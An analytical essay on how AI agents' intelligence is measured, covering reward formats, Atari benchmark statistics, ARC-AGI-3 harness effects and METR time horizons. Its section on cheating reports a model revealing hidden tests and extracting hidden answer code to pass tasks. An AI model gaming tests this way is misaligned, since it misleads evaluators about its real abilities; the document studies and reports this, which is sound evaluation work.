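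Such structures exist in mathematics. For example, an algorithm whose running time grows like *n*² is significantly slower than one whose running time grows like *n*, and *n*³ is slower still, but 2^*n* eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*. Whether rewards or intelligence have this structure is a separate question for each.

Alexander's main claim is that traditional reinforcement learning, in which rewards are real numbers, will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should be able to attempt tasks whose rewards can't be represented by real numbers. For example, a robot surgeon might have a series of bad procedures available, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient, and real-valued rewards can't express these differences.

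Alexander uses an example of two buttons to argue that a very large finite penalty or reward is not always a good enough substitute for an infinite one in practice. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue one gives an infinite reward on presses number 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on other presses. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the blue button is better at first. But after press number 1,048,576, the agent needs another 1,048,576 presses to get the next million, so the red button is now better. We could make the blue rewards grow as the gaps do, but Alexander objects that this amounts to writing the correct behaviour into the rewards, which is feasible only in simple environments.

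The example shows that some tasks need more than real-valued rewards, but an agent trained on real-valued rewards might still be able to understand or attempt those tasks. If Silver and colleagues are right, the agent might learn to reason about infinite rewards the same way it learns language, without ever receiving an infinite reward.

Alexander proposes either telling the agent which of two actions or sequences of actions is preferable, without using numbers, or using a richer number system for rewards. The simplest system he considers consists of formal series in powers of an infinitesimal ε, compared term by term, starting with the largest. These are fairly practical but still too limited for some tasks. He thinks hyperreal rewards will probably never be practical because the hyperreals are built using an ultrafilter. He finds the surreal numbers, a vast system that John Conway discovered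 while studying games, the most promising, although he hesitates to call them practical.

His claim about scores is more tentative. He considers it plausible that there is an endless series of artificial intelligences, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another significantly more intelligent than all of them. If so, every real-valued measure of intelligence is misleading in some cases. The Legg-Hutter measure is even more limited, because its scores lie between 0 and 1. If a significant difference is at least 0.01, a series of agents that are each significantly better than the last can have at most 101 members.

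But this problem is about the distances between scores, and real numbers can always put the agents in the right order. We can list the computable agents one by one, even though there are infinitely many. Given any consistent ranking, we go through the list and give each agent a number above those of the worse agents already scored and below those of the better ones, or the same number as an agent it ties with. This always works because there is another real number between any two. The two sinners could score 0.99 and 0.01. A cut-off for "sufficiently powerful" depends only on the order, so the Archimedean trap doesn't prevent us from defining one with real numbers.

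### Ordinals and growth rates

Some measures avoid this problem by using ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω² and larger ordinals. Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) applies them to an imaginary agent that only lists facts it knows. Computer programs can represent many ordinals. A program that prints nothing represents 0, a program that prints that program represents 1, and a program that prints all the programs in this series represents ω. The agent's score is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows such a program. Reaching larger ordinals requires repeatedly spotting a pattern and going beyond it, which Alexander thinks takes intelligence. However, the agents in his theory take no actions and receive no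 rewards, so a high score doesn't imply that an agent would do well in any environment.

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) uses growth rates to measure how well an agent predicts an opponent. In each round, the agent and its opponent both choose 0 or 1, and the agent wins if the choices match. Hibbard arranges the opponents in levels by how fast their computing time may grow as the game goes on. An agent's score is the highest level at which it eventually predicts every opponent without further mistakes. Unlike in the Legg-Hutter measure, difficult environments count for more than easy ones, and early mistakes don't matter. The score is a whole number, so it is still Archimedean. Recording the growth rate itself instead of the level would give a scale on which 2ⁿ lies above *n*, *n*², *n*³ and every other power of *n*.

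### Several objectives in one number

A reward can also be too simple because it is only one number, of whatever kind. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but they argue that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards.

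They also point out that a weighted sum can't pick out every reasonable compromise. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies:

| | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reckless | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always scores 0.4. One of the two extreme policies always scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy best. But someone who needs a minimum of both safety and speed would choose the balanced policy.

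This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each delivery, we could give the robot a reward equal to the lower of its two results. The balanced policy would then earn 0.4 and the others nothing.

A strict order of priority is harder to represent, such as when speed matters only between equally safe policies. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering in general. If all accidents are equally bad and the possible gain in speed is limited, a large enough penalty per accident works. No fixed penalty works when risk can vary continuously, because the smallest difference in risk would have to outweigh the largest difference in speed. Alexander's series in ε can express such priorities, with safety as the leading term.

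Abel and colleagues discuss a more basic difficulty. A standard reward function can capture a person's preferences only if they satisfy five conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the person must prefer one or consider them equally good. A person might have no such ranking of a walk on the beach and breakfast, or of happiness and justice, but using a single reward forces the designer to rank them anyway.

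Vamplew and colleagues think separate rewards also help an agent adapt. If a self-driving car learns about travel time, energy use and risk separately, it can change its behaviour quickly when its owner's priorities change. An agent that has received only the sum of these rewards has no record of how its actions affected each one. Vamplew and colleagues also worry that an agent that maximises one simple reward without limit may do great harm.

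Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is less decisive. They argue that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance, and that the value of food depends on how hungry the animal is. But a single reward can depend on hunger too. They also accept that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, yet produced animals with many drives. They concede that an artificial agent could conceivably develop several internal objectives in the same way while maximising one external reward, but argue that it is more practical to build the objectives in from the start. That seems right as engineering advice, but it leaves open whether intelligence could emerge from a single reward.

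Separate rewards would make agents harder to measure. All the measures so far assume that an agent's performance in one environment is a single number, V. If E1, E2 and E3 were three objectives within one task, the table would show how agents A, B and C perform in a single environment, and we would need to weight the objectives to rank the agents even in that environment.

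## Atari scores: averaging over a fixed set of games

Most researchers in deep reinforcement learning run an agent on a fixed set of tasks, put its scores on a common scale and average them, rather than use any of these formulas. Since the mid-2010s, the usual tasks have been games for the Atari 2600, a home video console from the 1970s. A software package, the Arcade Learning Environment, gives the agent the screen image and the points, and sends the agent's joystick movements to the game. Many papers use a set of 57 games or a selection from it.

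Averaging the raw points would make no sense, because a human tester scored about 15 in Pong and almost 70,000 in Private Eye. Researchers therefore convert the points to a *human-normalised score*:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play has a normalized score of 0, and the human tester has a score of 1, or 100%. In Breakout, for example, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for the tester, so an agent with 16.1 points has a normalized score of 0.5.

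Anyone can test an agent on a fixed list of 57 games and check the result, though the list looks arbitrary next to Legg and Hutter's sum over all computable environments. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats three reasons the software's creators gave for using Atari: the games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, each is interesting enough to represent situations an agent might face in practice, and people outside the research designed them, so experimenters could not tailor them to their own agents. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that all the games share one interface, so the same algorithm can attempt every game. The drawback is that success on these games may not carry over to anything else.

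### Mean, median and minimum

The normalised scores still have to become one number. If we treat E1, E2 and E3 as three games and the values of V as normalised scores, the three simplest methods give:

| | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Agent C | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

C has the highest mean because of its perfect score in E3. B ranks first by median because the median depends only on each agent's middle score, so C's median would be the same if it had scored 0.5 in E3 instead of 1.0. C ranks first again by minimum, since its worst score is higher than A's or B's.

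A comes last under all three methods, but a different human tester could put it first. Suppose the values are raw scores, random play earns 0, and the tester earns 0.3 in E1, 0.7 in E2 and 1.0 in E3. The mean normalised scores are then about 1.15 for A, 1.07 for B and 0.90 for C, which reverses the order. Dividing by the tester's score gives more weight to games the tester played badly. These weights therefore depend on how good one person was at each game, just as the Legg-Hutter weights depend on a reference machine. Voting over the games avoids this problem because it uses only rankings.

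### MuZero and Agent57

Two agents from the company DeepMind show how much the method of averaging can matter. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learns to predict rewards and good moves and uses the predictions to plan ahead. Agent57 followed in 2020. It learns 32 ways of playing at once, some of which explore the game while others collect points, and a controller picks the one that is working best. It also gives itself extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Badia and colleagues compared the two on all 57 games:

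| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human tester | 57 | 51 |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

The capped mean counts every score above 100% as 100% and every negative score as 0. MuZero wins by mean and median, and Agent57 wins by the other three measures.

MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean, but it did no better than random play in Venture. In Skiing, the tester came so close to the best possible score that perfect play gives only 108%, so an agent that went from random to perfect play there would raise its mean by less than 2 percentage points.

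Badia and colleagues think the capped mean describes general performance better because it emphasises the games where an agent is still below human level. This seems right for judging whether an agent is general. But all agents that beat the human tester on every game get the same maximum capped mean, which Agent57 has already reached. Badia and colleagues grant that Agent57 could still have a much higher uncapped mean, as MuZero does.

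That December, Google DeepMind (2020) announced that MuZero outperformed all earlier algorithms on Atari. Its mean and median scores were higher than even Agent57's.

Human-normalised scores seem to offer a cut-off that the other measures lack: 100% in every game. Agent57 passed it in 2020, but a program that has learned 57 video games separately is not what Silver and colleagues mean by general intelligence. Their conjecture therefore looks false if this is the cut-off for "sufficiently powerful", and defending it would require a higher cut-off or a different set of tasks.

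### Human testers, training time and tuning

On Atari, "above human level" means above one particular baseline. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that baseline is the score of a person with two hours of play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares it with the world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the baseline is 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200%. If the world records are set to 100% instead, Rainbow's median is 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. MuZero's median of over 2,000% on the usual scale is about half the median of the records.

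The records are also a flawed baseline because players set them over many hours, while most papers stop a game after 30 minutes or even 5. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Several agents have almost identical scores there because they all reach the time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the limit but ending a game if the agent earns no points for five minutes, partly because a bug can otherwise make Battle Zone go on for ever.

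The amount of training can matter even more. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives Agent57's scores after 1 billion and after 90 billion frames of play. In Alien, these are about 42% and 3,662%. The newer agent MEME reaches about 1,209% in Alien after 1 billion frames, which is far above Agent57's score with the same training but far below its score after 90 billion frames. At 60 frames per second, 90 billion frames are about 47 years of continuous play. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years, to overtake the human tester in Skiing.

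MuZero and Agent57 didn't have equal amounts of training either. MuZero's published result used 20 billion frames. The papers also report different scores for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues give a mean of 4,999% and a median of 2,041%, both still higher than Agent57's.

Tuning can also account for large differences. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that a newer network design and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) raised MuZero's median from 693% to 1,006%. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) recalls that the developers of the SimPLe agent claimed it outperformed Rainbow when training was short. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for short training and found it significantly stronger. Castro also compared Rainbow with DQN, the 2015 algorithm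 that first reached human level in many Atari games, and found that their ranking could depend on which games were selected.

Many games give the player several lives, and an experimenter can treat the loss of one as the end of the game during training, which teaches the agent to avoid dying. This choice is easy to overlook, but Castro found that it can greatly affect the results. Two popular software libraries end the game this way by default, and two others don't. Toromanoff and colleagues re-evaluated Rainbow without this help, with all 18 joystick actions available and with some random repetition of actions. Its median score relative to the world records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, a drop almost as large as the whole improvement from DQN to Rainbow.

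### Luck between training runs

Retraining an algorithm from scratch on the same game usually gives a different score, because its initial network and its exploration are random. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, the journal version of the MuZero paper, reports ten training runs in Q\*bert. Their mean score corresponds to about 1,785%, with a standard deviation of about 1,454 percentage points.

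In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how often such luck misleads researchers. Papers typically report 3 to 10 runs per game, because even 5 runs on more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The team trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported.

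The medians varied so much that some published conclusions were probably wrong. For example, the algorithm OTR had a higher published median than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. DER also seemed worse than a third algorithm, CURL, but CURL's developers had reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL. A reliable median would take about 50 to 100 runs per game, which few laboratories can afford.

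The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 0.1 in one game, and scores 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two others. Its true average scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. If we run each game once, the median is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.3. The bias differs between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel when we compare them. For one of the five algorithms, the bias from using 5 runs instead of 100 was more than a third of its lead over a rival.

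Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* instead. We pool the scores from all games and runs, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. With 26 games and 10 runs each, we average the middle 130 of 260 scores. Unlike the mean, the interquartile mean can't be dominated by a single huge score, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. They also recommend a confidence interval, calculated by drawing many new samples from the existing runs and recording how much the result varies.

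The running example has three scores, so dropping the lowest and highest quarters removes three quarters of the lowest score and three quarters of the highest. The interquartile mean therefore gives the middle score a weight of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. B and C tie at 0.55, and A gets 0.37.

The interquartile mean is a sensible choice for comparing algorithms with few runs, but it is a poor measure of generality. MuZero was below human level in six of 57 games. Applied to MuZero's average scores, the interquartile mean would discard all six because they fall in the bottom quarter, yet these failures distinguish MuZero from Agent57. Agarwal and colleagues also propose the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, which does count failures. On 55 Atari games, they found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on the measure. Recent algorithms had improved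 on average but seemed to do worse in games where they were below human level.

A confidence interval for the average doesn't show how much individual runs differ, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. The variation between runs matters to anyone who wants to use an agent, because they will probably train it only once.

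### Whether benchmarking is worth the cost

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that better statistics won't solve the problem, because a rigorous comparison usually takes too much computation. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated experiments of ordinary size. When all environments were weighted equally, the 95% confidence intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 runs per algorithm in each environment. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless one was clearly ahead.

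Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that 10 runs gave good confidence intervals on Atari 100k. They used more games and statistics less sensitive to extreme scores, which may explain much of the difference. But a correct interval can still be too wide to separate two similar algorithms, so 10 runs may not show which is better.

Jordan and colleagues mainly object that a benchmark shows which algorithm did best but not why. Of 144 experimental papers from a major conference in 2022, 91% included a benchmark and only 35% included an experiment on how an algorithm works. Jordan and colleagues ran one such experiment, in which an agent explores four connected rooms with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. They measured whether different methods of exploration improved the agent's decisions everywhere or only in the places it often visited. Starting the agent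 in rarely visited places improved its decisions across all the rooms, which its total reward alone would not have revealed.

Jordan and colleagues still find benchmarks useful for checking that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. Castro agrees that researchers have focused too much on performance, but defends Atari as a tool for understanding algorithms. Even if high scores are no longer impressive, researchers can still use the games to study what happens when they change one part of an agent or its environment. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) asks researchers to be clearer about what their benchmarks represent.

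The objection that evaluation takes too many runs applies mainly when agents have similar scores. We can tell that an agent plays Venture no better than chance with fewer than 1,000 runs. The objection about understanding is more serious for Silver and colleagues' conjecture. We can decide whether an agent is powerful in 57 known games without knowing why it does well. But the conjecture concerns rich environments that nobody has tested, and scores give little reason to expect success there unless we know what produced them.

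### Current practice and newer tasks

Papers from 2026 largely follow Agarwal and colleagues' advice on reporting, but not the call for many more runs. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human-normalised scores, interquartile means and 95% confidence intervals as best practice. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the interquartile mean because unusually high scores in Breakout, Boxing and Krull would inflate an ordinary mean. It uses five runs on each of 26 games.

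The reference scores remain a weak point because papers choose them differently, so the same percentage can mean very different things. *ANO* (2026) takes most of its human scores from the 2015 DQN paper, but for three games it uses round figures of 3,000 or 4,000 points from another source. For simulated robots, it uses an older algorithm's scores instead of human ones, so 100% means matching that algorithm. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the best possible score, as defined by earlier papers.

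Atari and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, remain in wide use, according to *Agentick* (2026). But Castro reports that many researchers now consider Atari saturated, since some agents exceed the human baseline after only two hours of play. *Building2Building* (2026) warns that repeatedly testing algorithms on the same tasks may lead researchers to fit their methods to those tasks. It lists several newer collections, including Procgen, which generates new levels for 16 types of game; RLBench, which has 100 tasks for robot arms; and MMBench, which has 200 tasks from games and robotics. *GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V into tasks that a program can check automatically.

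Another approach is to alter the old games. Delfosse and colleagues created more than 200 variations of Atari games by changing values in the console's memory. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and agents learn to watch the paddle to work out where the ball is. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent, the game should be no harder, but the agent plays worse. They also had 128 people practise one game each and then play a variation of it, and found that agents fail at simplified games but people don't.

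This is good evidence that a high score can come from a shortcut. But the agents had stopped learning before they were tested on the variations, so the results apply to the trained policies and don't show how quickly the learning algorithms would have adapted. Performance also didn't collapse for every agent, since IMPALA remained above human level on average in the altered games.

Researchers have also begun to use Atari games to test general-purpose AI models that process both images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) compares such models with reinforcement learning agents that were each trained on a single game. The specialised agents came first in 14 of 16 games. A human-normalised score would reflect this advantage, but not the fact that each specialised agent can play only one of the games.

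## Scoring today's AI agents: ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizon

The strongest AI agents today are language models that act over many steps, for example by writing and running code. They matter for Silver and colleagues' conjecture because reinforcement learning is part of their training. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as the product of years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and gets no reward from an environment, so even a very capable language model is only indirect evidence for a conjecture about reward.

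A language model by itself turns text into more text. To act in an environment, it needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions. An agent is a rule that turns a history into an action, so the agent being scored is the model together with its harness. The same model in another harness is a different agent, although scores usually appear under the model's name alone.

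### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Atari scores measure how well an agent plays known games, regardless of how long it took to learn them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, François Chollet proposed in 2019 that general intelligence is *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs particular tasks. Chollet later co-founded the foundation, which reserves the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that could learn every human skill with no more effort than people need.

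ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test, consists of simple games that the agent has never seen. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and make a plan. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the test. They considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, a practical check related to Kolmogorov complexity.

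Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level of a game, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level on their first attempt. An agent that completes it in *a* actions gets

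S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

and an agent that doesn't complete it gets 0. (The formula allows a score of up to 132%, although the text of the paper gives the limit as 115%.) An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never completes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed, and the total score is the average over all games.

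The designers square the ratio because they think an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person doesn't deserve half the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this also penalises exploration, which an agent needs in order to learn the rules. Squaring can even change the order of agents. If E1, E2 and E3 are three levels with equal weights, and the values in the running example are the ratios *h*/*a*, the averages are:

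| | Mean ratio | Mean squared ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.433 | 0.303 |
| Agent B | 0.500 | 0.297 |
| Agent C | 0.600 | 0.447 |

A overtakes B because squaring favours an agent with one excellent result over one with two fairly good ones.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time between moves. The test therefore measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much computation it uses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe criticised Legg and Hutter's measure for the same omission. One run of Astra over the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models cost about $26,000, or $475 per game, whereas the human participants received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

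### One model, two scores

When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The foundation already knew that a harness could greatly raise a model's score. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The researchers had developed the harness on three of the public games, and what they built into it didn't carry over to every new game.

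*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who design the harness. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. For its official results, it decided to give every model the same bare set-up, with no tools or game strategies.

But a bare set-up also affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletion, as it does in its own products, and the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games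 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, since it is hard to learn a game without remembering one's conclusions about it. OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games, so a score of 100% requires much more than average human performance.

In September, the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. On the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long records, the best score was 99.9%. The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons:

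| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored higher on the second harness with no reasoning effort than on the first with maximum effort. It also corrects a popular comparison, which TNW had published too, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

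Astra with one harness is a different agent from Astra with the other, and each figure is correct for one of them. ARC Prize takes a similar view and now reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

For the conjecture, the higher figure seems more relevant. If the question is whether a sufficiently powerful agent exists, it doesn't matter that a worse agent can be built from the same model. This argument would also admit the harness that replays human moves, so we need to exclude harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. Keeping earlier reasoning and summarising long records are useful for many tasks, so it seems fair to credit them to the agent. A harness with hints about particular games would be excluded, though some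 harnesses will fall between these cases.

These results also complicate the distinction between a learning algorithm and a trained policy. Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays, so in one sense it is a frozen policy, but it still learns each game because its input includes its past observations and conclusions. On the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own compact notation on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. The harness determines how much of this learning is kept from one move to the next.

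Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. The foundation considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when an agent matches human efficiency on games it sees for the first time. This is a stricter standard than human-level Atari scores, which agents can reach by practising each game separately. Whether Astra meets the foundation's standard depends on the harness.

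ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and are far simpler than the real world. A new game also may not be a new kind of task for a model, because a developer can train the model on many similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the code was.

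### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as how long people typically need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. In a task that takes about an hour, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and it has to infer the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a financial program run much faster.

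Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks. The team recorded over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the rating is two hours. The team estimated the time for 21 tasks without such data.

Next, each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a success or a failure. They fitted a curve to the results:

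p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the agent's probability of success, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. The fit determines *h* and β for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is 0 and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, a β of 0.86 and a horizon of one hour, the agent should succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

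OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Over the six years after GPT-2, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Horizons for an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew about as fast.

Unlike the Legg-Hutter measure, the time horizon can be calculated for real agents and gives difficult tasks more than negligible weight. It is also measured in hours, so a cut-off such as one month of human work has an obvious meaning. But it is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete. Nor does the agent have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded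 at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on which tasks and people METR chose. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. An eight-hour horizon measured against contractors may therefore be less than two hours when measured against maintainers.

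Later that month, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running the tests. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed considerably.

Time-horizon estimates become very uncertain when an agent can do nearly every task in the set. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of the limit of its ability. METR considers all values above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

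### When the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a task without doing what the task was meant to test. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy the task forbade. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

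Someone has to decide how to count these attempts. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, succeeds honestly in two, fails in three and cheats successfully in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if we discard the five attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. For Sol, the choice had an enormous effect:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
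|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Even if horizons double every four months, a 24-fold increase would take about a year and a half.

METR's usual method is to count cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It judged from other benchmarks and from the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had to approve the publication of these findings, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

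None of the three treatments is fully satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may cheat mostly on the tasks that are hardest to solve honestly. In Sol's case, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets a passing grade by any means, including cheating.

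This problem can't arise in the Legg-Hutter framework, because an environment there is a rule that gives rewards, and an agent that finds an unexpected way to collect them gets a higher V. We can call it cheating only because METR had an intention that its scoring program didn't fully capture. The third figure is therefore the closest to how Silver and colleagues define a good agent, yet few people would accept it as a measure of skill at software engineering. METR also says that the instructions and the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so the result would depend on the set-up even with a fixed rule for counting cheating.

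### Longer and messier tasks

METR extended its test in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but the models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

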